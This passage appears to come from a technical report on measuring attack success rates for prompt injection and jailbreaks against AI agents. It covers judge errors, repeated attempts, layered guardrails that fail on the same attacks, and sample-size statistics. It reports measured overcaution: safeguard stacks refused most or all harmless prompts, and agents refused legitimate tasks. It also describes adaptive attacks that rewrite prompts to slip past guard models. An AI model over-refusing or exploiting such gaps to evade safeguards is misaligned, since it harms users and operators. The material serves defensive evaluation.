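An attack can also fail because the agent does very little. In the tests for *Render Before Reading*, no attack on Claude Haiku 4.5 succeeded under the default system prompt, but the agent often put off financial actions when details were missing. The researchers used a prompt stating that the agent had enough information to act.

A strict success criterion can miss real harm. AgentDojo counts an attack as successful only if it achieves the attacker's exact goal, so a transfer to the wrong account counts as a failure. That is reasonable for theft, because the attacker receives nothing. But if the agent emailed Ana's record to a mistyped address, the attack would also count as a failure, even though a stranger might have received the record.

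Evaluators also need a rule for partial successes. When Debenedetti's group gave an agent two unrelated malicious tasks at once, it often completed only one. In *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), government AI institutes from several countries tested agents for data leaks and fraud, and counted partial execution as unsafe. In the injection tests, they also failed any agent that refused the user's legitimate task, so the share of failed tests is not an attack success rate.

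A benchmark's attack success rate also depends on its mix of goals. *BrowseSafe++* (2026), another web benchmark, reports that attacks on Claude Sonnet 5 succeeded in 40.6% of tasks where the goal concerned only the agent's answer, and in 7.9% where the agent had to change something in an application. The clinic can avoid choosing a single criterion by recording each event in its own column and reporting disclosure separately. On the database version of Enkrypt AI's scheduler, those columns would have shown 48 scored successes and one leak.

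### One log, four rates

Suppose the clinic tests ten goals and allows three attempts at each. The judge marks four of the 30 attempts as successes.

| Goal | Scored successes | Attempts that disclosed data |
|---|---|---|
| Read Ben Cole's diagnosis | 2 | 2 |
| Email Ana's record to an outside address | 1 | 0, because a rule blocked the email |
| List every patient | 1 | 0, because the database returned only the asker's row |
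| Seven other goals | 0 | 0 |

This log supports four success rates:

| What the tester counts | Calculation | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts scored as successful | 4 of 30 | 13% |
| Goals with a scored success | 3 of 10 | 30% |
| Attempts that disclosed data | 2 of 30 | 7% |
| Goals with a disclosure | 1 of 10 | 10% |

A vendor could advertise the 7% for its own guardrail and quote the 30% for a competitor's, and both figures would be correct. The 10% is the most useful figure for the clinic because it shows the share of goals an attacker could reach with three attempts at each. Counting conversations would match counting goals if all three attempts at a goal were messages in one chat, and would match counting attempts if each attempt began a new chat.

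None of these rates shows how many people an attack affected, so the number of records disclosed belongs next to the rate.

Published figures depend on the unit in the same way. In the prompt injection contest that Dziemian and colleagues describe, participants submitted 67,634 of their 271,588 attempts for judging. The 8,648 successes were 3.2% of attempts but 12.8% of submissions. The 3.2% rate counts every unsubmitted attempt as a failure, while the 12.8% rate comes from a selective sample, because participants saw the agent's response before deciding whether to submit. The rate by model is 100%, since at least one attack succeeded against every model.

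### What a success rate estimates

*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) treats an attack success rate (ASR) as an estimate of a probability that the tester has to define. The definition must specify what counts as success, the population of attack goals, and the conditions under which the attacker works. At the clinic, an attack could count as a success if another patient's diagnosis appears in text the attacker can read. The tester could pick the target patients at random and give the attacker an ordinary patient login and ten messages. The ASR would then estimate the probability that an attacker with that login exposes a randomly chosen patient's diagnosis within ten messages.

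The researchers set two conditions for comparing attack success rates. The first, conceptual coherence, requires that the underlying probabilities be meaningful to compare. A medical trial that compared two-year survival on a new drug with three-year survival on an old one would fail this condition. The second, measurement validity, requires that each rate accurately measure its own probability. A larger sample reduces chance variation but can't fix a failure of either condition.

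Their main example is a 2023 paper that introduced Generation Exploitation, an attack that varies the settings that control how random a model's replies are. The paper reported a success rate of 89% on Llama 2 13B Chat, compared with 31% for an older attack, Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), and concluded that the new attack was more effective.

The two attacks had very different numbers of chances. GCG spent 500 steps refining a string of characters to add to each harmful request, and then the model produced a single response for the judge. Generation Exploitation collected eight responses under each of 49 settings, 392 in all, and a scoring model picked the most promising one for the judge. If each response had only a 1% chance of success, at least one of the 392 would succeed with a probability of

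`1 − 0.99³⁹² = 0.98`

or 98%. Generation Exploitation may still be the better attack, but a best-of-392 rate and a one-attempt rate can't show it. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest giving GCG 392 chances too, by testing that many of the strings it produced along the way.

They also ran the model 49 times on each of 100 harmful requests under each setting. About 20% of single responses succeeded at all but the highest levels of randomness, but the share of requests with at least one success in 49 rose with randomness. Greater randomness lowered the chance of success for many requests, but it gave a small chance to others that had almost none, and 49 attempts were often enough to produce a success.

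In another test, the researchers sent each of 160 requests to Llama 2 7B Chat 50 times, without any jailbreak. At high randomness, 83% of the requests succeeded at least once. The best of 17 jailbreaks in an earlier study had reached 88% on the same model with about 50 attempts, though that study used a different judge. A new attack should therefore have to beat plain repetition.

An attack's goal can also be invalid. Some of the 160 supposedly harmful requests asked for things like tips on using adult dating apps. Chouldechova's group looked at ten requests meant to violate OpenAI's rules on political activity and found that answering one would clearly break the rules, answering two clearly would not, and the other seven were borderline. Many asked only whether the model could do something. At the clinic, a similarly flawed test would count "Yes" as a successful attack when someone asks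 whether the agent can look up other patients.

All the researchers work for Microsoft, and their examples are older chat models, not agents. But the argument about repeated attempts is arithmetic, so it applies to any test that allows them.

### Repeated attempts

The formula for repeated attempts, `1 − (1 − p)ᵏ`, also gives the share of goals an attacker can expect to reach, but only if the attempts are independent and every goal is equally vulnerable. Under those conditions, a 5% success rate per attempt (*p*) means that 20 attempts at each goal (*k*) would reach about 64% of the goals. But if one goal in 20 always falls and the others never do, the attacker reaches 5% of the goals whether they make one attempt at each or 20. The one-attempt success rate is 5% in both cases, so it isn't enough to predict what a persistent attacker would achieve.

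CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* describes five malicious tasks that succeeded 57% of the time on average against a 2024 version of Claude. With 25 attempts at each task, the average chance of at least one success was 80%. It would have been almost 100% if the tasks had been equally vulnerable, so some must have been much harder than others. They also differed in how much harm they would do, from sending a harmless email to stealing and deleting files. Both differences are reasons to report each task's results separately.

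For a given one-attempt success rate, the share of goals achieved after repeated attempts is highest when all goals are equally vulnerable, if each goal's chance stays the same from one attempt to the next. An attacker who revises the attack can exceed that maximum. In *BrowseSafe++*, the original attacks succeeded on 0.59% of 1,024 tasks against the model Kimi K2. Repeated attempts at that rate would succeed on at most 32% of tasks after 64 attempts. With revisions, attacks succeeded on 95.4%, so better attacks, or errors by the judge, must account for most of the increase.

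The success rate on the first attempt was a poor guide to which model was more vulnerable. Attacks succeeded on the first attempt in 2.05% of tasks against Claude Sonnet 5 and 0.49% against GPT-5.5. After up to 64 attempts, the rates were 30.7% and 65.2%, respectively.

Resending the same prompt helps an attacker less than it would if each attempt were independent, because some prompts work repeatedly and others never do. *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* (2026) estimates that ten repeats of a single prompt would succeed at least once in 93.6% of cases. Ten independent attempts, each with a success rate of about 50%, would do so in 99.9% of cases. This is weak evidence for the size of the gap, since it comes from a very small model and two samples per prompt. The researchers didn't keep the raw log, so nobody can recompute the estimate from the original samples.

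Benchmarks summarise repeated attempts in opposite ways. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026) reports the share of scenarios in which the first *k* attempts all failed. In the clinic's log, that would be 70% for three attempts, or 100% minus the 30% above. *DUMA-Bench* (2026) reports successes per attempt and a stricter measure that requires all *k* trials to succeed.

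In *Bank-World* (2026), which tests ordinary banking work, a Gemini model completed 19 of 25 tasks (76%) at least once in eight attempts, but completed no task all eight times. A bank that wants reliable work should look at the second result, but the first kind of measure is more relevant to data theft because an attacker needs to succeed only once.

### Four kinds of judge

The simplest way to judge an attack is to search the output for particular text. This takes little compute and gives consistent results. It works well if each invented patient has a unique detail that the agent copies exactly, but it misses paraphrases. For harmful requests, testers often search for refusal phrases instead, the loose measure that Cognetti and Krishnamachari used for Jev.

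Chouldechova's group cites a case in which the choice of judge changed which model appeared more vulnerable to a jailbreak. A rule-based judge put the jailbreak's success rate at 24% against Claude Haiku and 40% against Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A ChatGPT judge put the rates at 64% and 36%.

AgentDojo and *AutoPI* (2026), which uses AgentDojo's test cases, determine whether an attack succeeded by checking the state of the simulated environment, such as whether the attacker's mailbox contains Ana's record. Wording is unlikely to distort the result of a state check, but these checks cover only what the developer thought to include. A program that checks for changed bookings and sent emails won't detect a diagnosis in the agent's reply.

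Some criteria require reading the agent's reply. In the contest that Dziemian's group ran, 32 of 41 scenarios combined a program that checked the agent's actions with a model that scored its final reply from 0 to 10. An attack succeeded only if the reply scored above 7 on every criterion, including whether it hid the attack from the user. An attack that the agent openly reported would therefore count as a failure, even if the data had already leaked. The organisers chose the threshold of 7 from experience with earlier contests and did not tune it on this one.

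Model judges can recognise a paraphrased diagnosis, but their accuracy varies widely. In *SciIntBench* (2026), a test of research ethics, two leading models each agreed with the majority of three human annotators about 91% of the time. In the institutes' exercise, which is closer to the clinic's case, two model judges disagreed with people 15% to 41% of the time, depending on the judge and the language. The judges were usually more lenient. For example, when an agent began a malicious task and then stopped to ask for clarification, people marked it unsafe, but some model judges passed it.

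Other model judges count too many attacks as successes. *MultiBreak* (2026) reports that Llama Guard marked many harmless answers as unsafe, while GPT-4.1-mini made this mistake less often but agreed less with human judgments. Switching between two newer judges changed the attack success rate by about 30% for two of the tested models.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared four specialised judges with 6,642 human labels. On a sample with equal numbers of harmful and harmless outputs, the judges performed only slightly better than chance. This result applies only to outputs that another judge had already flagged as harmful, because the researchers had people label only those to save effort. That removed the obvious refusals, which judges presumably find easy, and left no way to count the harmful outputs that the first judge missed. The study still shows that one judge's positive verdicts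 can be very unreliable, since people rated only 1,437 of the flagged outputs, or 22%, as harmful (the paper attaches the percentages to the wrong groups). Agreement between judges was not reliable either, because nearly all of them made the same mistake on some requests.

Testers usually check the other judges against people, but people are slow and don't always agree. The institutes' annotators disagreed about whether it was acceptable to send personal data to a doctor without anonymising it. The clinic can settle such cases in advance by writing down who may receive which data. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) warns that errors in human labels carry over into the error rates that testers calculate for a model judge.

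### How judge errors change the rate

Let *a* be the true share of attacks that succeed. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of real successes that the judge scores as successes, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of real failures that it scores as successes. The expected ASR is

`expected ASR = TPR × a + FPR × (1 − a)`

If 1% of attacks succeed, 2,000 attempts produce 20 real successes. A judge with a true positive rate of 90% and a false positive rate of 5% detects 18 of them, but also marks 99 of the 1,980 failures as successes. The measured attack success rate is then 117 out of 2,000, or 5.9%, and only 15% of the scored successes are real.

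Such a judge hides much of a good guardrail's effect. If attacks truly succeed 20% of the time without the guardrail and 1% with it, the measured rate will fall from 22% to 5.9%, so a twentyfold reduction will look less than fourfold. Even a perfect guardrail would appear to let 5% of attacks through.

Repeated attempts make false positives much worse. If the same judge makes independent errors and the tester stops at the first scored success, an agent that never discloses anything will appear to fail on

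`1 − 0.95²⁰ = 0.64`

or 64% of goals after 20 attempts. *A Coin Flip for Safety* found this problem with Best-of-N, an attack that makes up to 10,000 attempts per request. In one comparison, it had the highest success rate as the judge scored it and the lowest after the researchers multiplied each rate by the share of positive verdicts that people had confirmed. They recommend collecting several positive verdicts per goal instead of stopping at the first. A clinic with few scored successes can have a person check all of them.

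Checking only the positives won't reveal missed successes. For that, a person also has to label a random sample of the attempts that the judge scored as failures. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) and *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) both combine a small set of human labels with a large set of judge labels. With estimates of the TPR and FPR, the clinic can solve the formula for the true rate:

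`a = (ASR − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)`

When successes are rare, the correction is sensitive to small errors in the estimated false positive rate (FPR). In the example, an FPR estimate of 4% instead of 5% would give a true rate of 2.2%, and an estimate of 5.5% would give 0.4%.

The clinic also needs to measure the judge's error rates separately for each version of the agent it compares. Chouldechova's group gives an example of two systems on which attacks actually succeed half the time. The judge is 80% accurate on both, but it tends to miss successes on one and raise false alarms on the other, so the measured rates are 46% and 60%. A guardrail could cause the same problem by changing how replies look. If it replaces a diagnosis with a placeholder, a model judge might still count the reply as a disclosure.

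### When the judge gives no verdict

A model judge may refuse to assess a transcript because of its content, or return an answer that the scoring software can't read. If the software looks for the word "success" and treats everything else as a failure, each of these cases lowers the attack success rate. They need their own category, separate from refusals by the agent, which are real outcomes of the test.

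*SciIntBench* reports how often each judge model gave no valid verdict. Of 21,600 responses, GPT-5.5 gave none on 0.5% and Claude Opus 4.7 gave none on 4.5%. When attacks seldom succeed, 4.5% can exceed the success rate. Suppose the clinic's judge scores 30 of 1,000 attempts as successes and gives no verdict on 45. The attack success rate is 3.0% if all 45 were failures and 7.5% if all were successes. Excluding them gives 3.1%, but this assumes they resemble the other attempts, and a judge may be most likely to refuse when a transcript is full of patients' records.

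The denominator also has to be explicit. Seah's group allowed annotators to mark a case as "NA" when, for example, a technical failure made it impossible to assess. They left these cases out when they compared judges with people, but their formula for the pass rate divides by all tasks, so an NA case lowers the rate just as an unsafe one does. In *AutoPI*, an attempt that can't be scored still uses up part of the attacker's budget, which slightly favours the defence. The clinic could instead rerun attempts that failed for technical reasons and have a person assess the transcripts that the judge refused. If any attempts remain unscored, it can publish their number and the range of rates that would be possible if they were scored.

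## How much do several layers protect together?

The clinic may know what share of attacks each guardrail misses when tested alone. The usual way to estimate what two guardrails miss together is to multiply. If each of two filters misses 20% of attacks, the pair should miss

`0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04`

or 4%. This is correct only if the filters fail independently, meaning that an attack that has passed one filter is no more likely than any other attack to pass the other. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) gives an example in which independent protections bring the chance of failure down to one in ten billion. If the protections tend to fail on the same attacks, the true figure can be far higher.

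### An example with assumed figures

Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, work through the calculation for an insurance company's assistant, which answers staff questions from policy documents and claims files. They assume that the model itself resists 60% of direct prompt injections, that an input filter stops 70% and that an output filter stops 50%. The share that gets past all three is

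`0.4 × 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.06`

or 6%. The table shows the share of attacks that still succeed as the company adds protections.

| Protections in place | Direct injection | Indirect injection | Unauthorised retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 40% | 80% | 100% |
| Plus input filter | 12% | 76% | 100% |
| Plus output filter | 6% | 42% | 100% |
| Plus document access control | 6% | 42% | 2% |
| Plus a quarantined model for untrusted text | 6% | 4.2% | 2% |

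These percentages follow from assumed values, not from measurements of any product. Darapaneni and colleagues also simulated 2,000 requests of each kind, and the results were within 1.5 percentage points of the formula's. The simulation used the same assumptions, so it checks only the arithmetic.

In unauthorised retrieval, an employee asks for a claim file she is not authorised to open. The filters have nothing to detect in such a request, so their assumed miss rate is 100%, and multiplying by it leaves the combined miss rate unchanged. Only document access control lowers the combined rate, by restricting access to documents as row-level security restricts access to rows. An operator with five protections may therefore have only one against a particular attack, as the clinic does when a patient asks for her neighbour's record.

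The remaining 2% could mean that access control fails at random on one request in 50, so an attacker has to keep trying. It could also mean that one document in 50 has the wrong permissions, so an attacker who finds it can open it every time.

Darapaneni and colleagues give three reasons why real layers may not be independent. Layers built on models from the same family can misread the same text. An input filter and an output filter may both fail on Telugu written in Latin script. An attack can also pass from the quarantined model to the privileged one through the channel that connects them, which reduces the dual LLM pattern to a single layer.

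### Filters that miss the same attacks

For two layers that check the same attacks, an exact formula takes the overlap into account:

`share missed by both = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))`

Here p₁ and p₂ are the shares of attacks that each layer misses, and ρ (rho) is the correlation between their misses. If ρ is zero, the formula reduces to simple multiplication. For two filters that each miss 20%, a correlation of 0.5 gives

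`0.04 + 0.5 × 0.16 = 0.12`

or 12%, three times the figure for independent filters. At a correlation of 1 the filters miss exactly the same attacks, so the pair misses 20% and the extra filter adds nothing.

Adding a correlated filter can still be worthwhile. At a correlation of 0.5, the added filter reduces the share of missed attacks from 20% to 12%. But it misses 60% of the attacks that reach it, compared with 20% when tested alone.

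Filters don't need a similar design to miss the same attacks, because some attacks are harder to detect than others. Suppose half of the attacks are crude and each filter misses 2% of them, while the other half are subtle and each filter misses 38%. Each filter still misses 20% overall. Even if the filters fail independently within each group, the pair misses

`0.5 × 0.02² + 0.5 × 0.38² = 0.072`

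or 7.2%, not 4%. An attacker who sends only subtle attacks gets 14% of them through, and one who finds a message that passes both filters can send it again.

### A test of seven safeguards

Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, measured how far such overlaps occur. They put seven safeguards around Vicuna-7B, a small open chat model from 2023, and tried to make it comply with 100 harmful requests. The safeguards were:

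- a filter for improbable text
- a filter for unusual tokens
- a guard model that classifies prompts and replies
- two probes that read the chat model's activations at different depths
- a system prompt that encourages refusal
- a perturbation aggregator, which sends the model several slightly altered copies of a message and takes a majority vote

The main attack was adaptive. It combined stock framing sentences with each request and typically tried about 720 versions. The researchers ran it three times against each safeguard.

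They distinguish three quantities that people often confuse:

- Overlap on the same goals: testers attack each safeguard separately and check whether the same harmful requests succeed. The attack text may differ each time.
- Overlap on the same inputs: testers give every safeguard the same attack texts and count the texts that pass both members of a pair. The correlation formula describes this overlap.
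- Success against the whole stack: testers attack all the safeguards together, as a real attacker would.

Measuring how often filters fail on the same attacker goals can't replace measuring how often they fail on the same inputs. An attacker seeking Ben Cole's diagnosis might use one message to get past the clinic's input filter and another to get past its output filter, although neither message would get past both. The filters would then fail on the same goal but not on the same message.

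Without any safeguard, attacks succeeded 74% of the time. The guard model reduced the success rate to 3%, and the perturbation aggregator reduced it to 65%. The other five safeguards left it between 72% and 75%, within the margin of error of the rate with no safeguard.

The results don't show that any two safeguard designs share a particular flaw. On the same goals, pairs of safeguards that did not include the guard model had correlations of 0.49 to 0.65. None clearly exceeded the average correlation of 0.62 between two runs of the same attack with no safeguard. The model complied with some harmful requests more readily than others, and allowing for this removed 71% of the average correlation.

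The low correlations (at most 0.11) for pairs of safeguards that include the guard model aren't good evidence of independence either. If one safeguard lets through 3% of attacks and another 74%, their correlation can't exceed about 0.10, even if every attack that gets past the stronger one also gets past the weaker one.

The test on the same inputs used 800 attack prompts. The improbable-text filter and one of the probes blocked none of them. Both passed on the model's own replies, so the correlation between them was 1.0. Without a comparison run that had no safeguards, a reader might have concluded that the two shared a blind spot rather than that neither had any effect.

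### The guard model under a second attack

The guard model's 3% failure rate also depended on the attack. In a second attack, a language model used the target's replies to rewrite its prompts. It got past the guard model 19% of the time with about 24 versions per request, a thirtieth of the number used in the first attack. The guard flagged the stock framing sentences as an attempted jailbreak but classified some of the rewritten requests as harmless.

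Alotaibi and Ahmed defend the guard by noting that 81% of these attempts still failed. That is weak support, because 78% of the second attack's attempts failed even with no safeguard. The comparison may be slightly unfair to the guard, since in the main test the searches against a safeguard started from prompts already refined on the undefended model. Even so, the guard seemed to remove nearly all of the risk under one attack but removed little of it under another, so an estimate that multiplied by 3% would have been badly wrong.

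### The stack as a whole

The researchers then attacked all the safeguards together. They also attacked a stack without the guard model, because the guard blocked so much that it was hard to measure what the other safeguards contributed.

| Estimate or measurement | Six safeguards, no guard model | All seven |
|---|---|---|
| Separate success rates multiplied (calculated) | 14% | 0.4% |
| Goals that succeeded against every safeguard separately | 47% | 1.7% |
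| Strongest safeguard alone | 65% | 3.0% |
| Whole stack attacked | 57% | 2.3% |

The 14% is far too low mainly because each of the six attack success rates already includes the model's own resistance, so multiplying them counts that resistance six times. Operators could easily make this mistake with published rates. They should first work out what share of otherwise successful attacks each safeguard lets through, and then multiply those shares. Five of these six safeguards let through nearly all such attacks.

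Counting the goals that succeeded against every safeguard separately gives a better estimate, 47%, but attacks on the full stack still succeeded more often than that. Alotaibi and Ahmed attribute the gap to interactions between the safeguards, but random variation between attack runs could explain much of it. If two runs against the undefended model each succeeded on 74% of the goals, with a correlation of 0.62, both would succeed on about 67% of them. That is seven percentage points below the rate for a single run, with no safeguards involved. The four pairs of safeguards that Alotaibi and Ahmed tested as small stacks had gaps of about seven to nine points.

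Comparing a combination with its strongest safeguard avoids this problem. None of the four pairs did better than its stronger member alone. Adding five safeguards to the perturbation aggregator reduced attack success from 65% to 57%, a modest gain given the extra computation and false blocks.

### False blocks across a stack

If any layer can refuse a request, false blocks accumulate. For independent layers with false block rates f₁ to fₙ, the combined rate is

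`1 − (1 − f₁)(1 − f₂)…(1 − fₙ)`

Three independent filters that each wrongly block 1% of legitimate requests would together block 2.97%. If patients make 100,000 legitimate requests a day, the filters would block 2,970 of them. They would block only 1,000 if they all made mistakes on the same requests. Overlapping mistakes therefore reduce the number of false blocks, but they weaken protection when the filters miss the same attacks.

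*CivicShield* (2026), a design for government chatbots, uses this formula to estimate a false block rate of 7.8% for seven layers. The design lowers the estimate to about 2.6%, partly because an alarm from one layer raises a risk score instead of blocking the request. An attack that only one layer detects might therefore get through. The 4.9% that Darapaneni and colleagues calculate for their two filters is also an estimate.

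Alotaibi and Ahmed measured false blocks on 100 harmless prompts written to resemble the harmful ones. Vicuna refused 8% of them with no safeguards, and the refusal prompt alone raised this to 39%. When the safeguards were tested separately, 60% of the prompts were refused by at least one of them. The formula for independent layers gives 81%, so the safeguards often refused the same prompts. But when the safeguards ran together as a stack, they refused 83%.

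No safeguard had refused the extra 23 prompts on its own. The refusal prompt and the perturbation aggregator both change how the model generates its reply, and together they caused refusals that neither caused alone. A prediction made by adding up each safeguard's separate results can't include these refusals.

In a repeat of the test on Llama-2-7b, a more cautious model, none of 300 attacks got through all seven safeguards. The stack also refused all 100 harmless prompts, half of which the model would have refused without the safeguards.

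### What applies to an agent with patient records

The study tested single-message jailbreaks against two small, old chat models. Neither model had tools or access to private records, and the study counted an attack as successful if it produced a harmful answer, not if it disclosed personal data. So the clinic can't use the 57% to estimate its risk, or the 83% to estimate how many patients it would turn away. Errors by the automated judge add uncertainty, but not enough to explain the drop from 74% to 3% under the main attack.

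The reasoning about overlap does apply, because it doesn't depend on the kind of attack. Multiplying the miss rates of two filters would be the same mistake whether attackers wanted harmful advice or a patient's diagnosis. A clinic would also need to test more than one kind of attack and measure the complete system.

*MAS-Guard* (Kachuee, Htut and colleagues, 2026) tested a whole stack on agents. The stack combines checks in ordinary code, such as whether two agents may exchange messages, with language models that look for injections and unintended tool calls. Across six benchmarks, including AgentLeak, it reduced overall attack success by 71.5% to 86.3%, depending on whether the agents used GPT-5.6-Terra, Grok 4.3 or Muse Glimmer. About 14 to 29 of every 100 previously successful attacks would therefore still succeed. Ordinary task performance met the researchers' criterion. The researchers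 work at Oracle and tested their own system, and the overall reduction doesn't show whether its layers failed on different attacks.

Alotaibi and Ahmed's seven safeguards were all meant to recognise an attack or influence the model's reply. None limited access to data, so the clinic can't learn from the study how a filter and a database rule would work together.

### Fixed rules and language models

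*Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) compared two kinds of layer on 1,119 actions that an agent might propose, such as running a command. Of these, 560 should have been blocked. The first kind was a set of 174 text patterns, and the second was four language models that judged whether each action was dangerous.

| Pair | Missed by each alone | Expected together if independent | Missed by both |
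|---|---|---|---|
| Text patterns and a language model | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% |
| Two language models | 10.5% and 10.5% | 1.1% | 5.2% |

The correlation formula gives about 0.43 for the two language models and close to zero for the mixed pair. Using models from different companies didn't clearly help. Studies of language models as graders also found overlapping errors. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine models provided about as much evidence as two independent ones, and in *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), ten provided about as much as 3.5.

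A layer's accuracy on its own didn't show how much it would add to the others. Yang added patterns that reduced the pattern layer's miss rate from 13.9% to 11.1%, counting actions referred to a person as misses. But the new patterns caught nothing that a panel of three language models had let through.

Yang does not claim to have established independence. The sample was too small to establish it for most of the mixed pairs, and no attacker adapted to the layers. The patterns and test cases came from Yang's own project, which had added patterns after seeing some of the cases. The patterns missed 52.9% of a set of cases from areas they did not cover. On another team's collection of risky code, the mixed pairs were only about midway between complete overlap and independence.

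Text patterns are a poor substitute for database permissions because an attacker can avoid them by rephrasing an action, while a row-level policy applies regardless of the wording. In *Silent Egress* (2026), a small model tried to send data to an attacker in all 30 runs, and a list of approved web domains blocked every attempt.

A filter that estimates intent usually fails because of something in the text, such as unfamiliar wording, another language or an unusual format. A correct row-level policy still applies in all these cases. Row-level protection fails because of setup mistakes, such as letting the agent connect through the table owner's account, and these don't make a message harder for the filter to recognise. This is a good reason to expect little correlation between the two layers' failures, although the expectation is based on reasoning rather than measurement.

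Layers can still fail together, even without an attack, when they share a cause of failure. Suppose a reused database connection carries Ana's identity into Ben's request. The row-level policy then returns Ana's record. An output filter that lets patients see their own data also approves the reply if it takes the identity from the same connection.

### Evidence of independent failure

To find out whether its layers fail together, the clinic would have to record each layer's result on the same attacks, even when another layer has already blocked them. An ordinary log won't show this, because when the database rule works, the filters have nothing to catch.

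The clinic could therefore introduce mistakes into a test copy with invented patients. It could connect the agent through the owner's account, leave out the user's identity, or add a policy that is too broad, and then count how many of the leaks the filters catch. If the filters catch the same share of leaks from each mistake, that is some evidence that they are a useful backup. If they miss nearly every leak caused by a wrong identity, the two layers share a weakness that an average miss rate would hide.

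The test also needs enough attacks. If two independent layers each miss 10% of attacks, about one attack in a test of 100 will get past both, which is too few to tell independence from a moderate correlation. With 1,000 attacks, the clinic would expect about ten to get past both layers if the layers were independent and about 55 if the correlation between their misses were 0.5.

Even a large static test measures overlap only on its own attacks, so the clinic also needs an adaptive test against the assembled system.

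## What does a measured success rate say about a deployed agent?

A red-team test counts successful attacks, such as the three in 60 that Enkrypt AI recorded against its best-protected scheduler. The clinic needs to know how many patients real attackers would expose. The count doesn't tell it that, partly because the result is subject to chance and partly because an attack success rate (ASR) leaves out relevant information.

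### Chance in a test of 60 attacks

Three successes in 60 is a rate of 5%, but another 60 attacks of the same kinds might have produced one success or six. A confidence interval gives the range of true rates that fit the result. The simplest method adds and subtracts 1.96 standard errors. Here that gives −0.5% to 10.5%, and a rate can't be negative. The Wilson interval works better for small counts:

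`(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)`

In this formula, p is the measured rate, n is the number of attacks and z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. For three successes in 60, the interval runs from 1.7% to 13.7%. If testers repeated the test many times with newly drawn attacks, about 95% of their intervals would contain the true rate.

Enkrypt AI argues that its three successful attacks were not real breaches. Even if that is right, 60 attacks without a success can only rule out attack success rates above about 4.9%, with 95% confidence. An agent with a true rate of r resists 60 independent attacks with probability (1 − r)⁶⁰, which is 5% when r is about 4.9%. To bring that limit below 1%, testers would need about 300 attacks without a success.

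Both calculations treat every attack as a separate draw. Repeats of one attack tend to succeed or fail together, and so do rewordings of one trick. If each goal has m runs and the correlation between them is ρ, then n runs are worth about

`n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)`

independent ones. The clinic's earlier plan, with 60 goals and three repeats, had 180 runs per version. At a correlation of 0.5, those are worth 90.

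The interval also applies only to attacks like those in the sample. Enkrypt AI's testers typed all their attacks to the agent, so 13.7% is not an upper limit on the success rate of instructions hidden in a referral letter. Real attackers also don't choose their messages at random, since they can reuse one that works.

Chouldechova and colleagues distinguish three kinds of claims that people base on a measured attack success rate. A description reports the test result, for example that 5% of these attacks succeeded. An inference predicts that about 5% of similar attacks would succeed, and a confidence interval helps with it only if the sample represents the wider population. An evaluation judges the agent to be safe, or safer than another, and also depends on whether the rate measures the right thing.

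### Two versions, the same attacks

Suppose the clinic replays 200 attacks against its current agent and against a new version. Ten succeed against the current agent (5%) and four against the new one (2%). A standard test for two separate samples gives a probability of about 10% that chance alone would produce a gap this large.

The samples aren't separate, though, because both versions faced the same attacks. McNemar's test, a paired test, sets aside every attack that had the same result on both versions and examines how the others divide. If the versions were equally vulnerable, each of those attacks would be as likely to succeed only against one as only against the other, like a coin toss. The same two rates can hide very different divisions:

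| Result of the attack | Case 1 | Case 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Succeeded against both versions | 4 | 1 |
| Succeeded only against the current version | 6 | 9 |
| Succeeded only against the new version | 0 | 3 |
| Failed against both | 190 | 187 |
| Probability of so uneven a division by chance | 3% | 15% |

In the first case, all six coin tosses fell the same way, which has a probability of 2 × 0.5⁶, or 3%. That is fairly good evidence that the new version is better. In the second, the new version stopped nine attacks but let through three that the current one had stopped, and chance could easily explain the difference. A reader who sees only the two rates can't tell these cases apart.

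Distinguishing 5% from 2% reliably takes more attacks than most tests have. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference, with a 5% risk of a false finding, two separate samples each need about

`(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.05 × 0.95 + 0.02 × 0.98) / 0.03² = 585`

attacks. Pairing reduces this to about 260 if the new version never fails where the current one held. If the results on the two versions are unrelated, pairing saves nothing. A test of 60 attacks is big enough only for large differences, such as Enkrypt AI's fall from 80% to 5%.

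### From successes to exposed records

The expected harm depends on three quantities:

`expected records exposed = attempts × success rate × average records per success`

An agent with a lower attack success rate can still expose more people's data. Suppose two agents each face 1,000 attacks. On the first, 5% of attacks succeed and each success exposes one record, for a total of 50. On the second, only 0.5% succeed, but each success exposes 100 records, for a total of 500. If every record belongs to a different person, the second agent exposes ten times as many people as the first. If its five successful attacks all expose the same 100 records, it still exposes twice as many.

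A small test would probably not reveal the second agent's problem. At a true success rate of 0.5%, 60 attacks have a 74% chance of producing no successes. Testers would need about 600 attacks to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one.

The average can also depend on a single event. One of the 23 leaks from Enkrypt AI's unprotected scheduler contained 100 Social Security numbers. If each of the others had exposed one patient, that leak would account for 82% of the exposed records. Limiting each lookup to one patient, for example, can reduce the size of a leak without changing the ASR, so a comparison based on ASR would not show this benefit.

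The number of attempts is the hardest quantity to estimate because attackers, unlike testers, don't fix it in advance. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1, the report published with the model in September 2026, points out that an attacker can send the same email to a thousand inboxes and reach every agent that summarises them. If each agent had a 0.1% chance of following an instruction hidden in the email, the attacker would succeed once on average with a single attempt against each agent.

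### Detection and response

Anthropic's card also notes that repeated attempts make detection more likely. A success rate takes no account of this. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability p, and each failed attempt has a probability d of setting off an alarm that locks the attacker out. The chance that he ever succeeds is

`p / (p + d − pd)`

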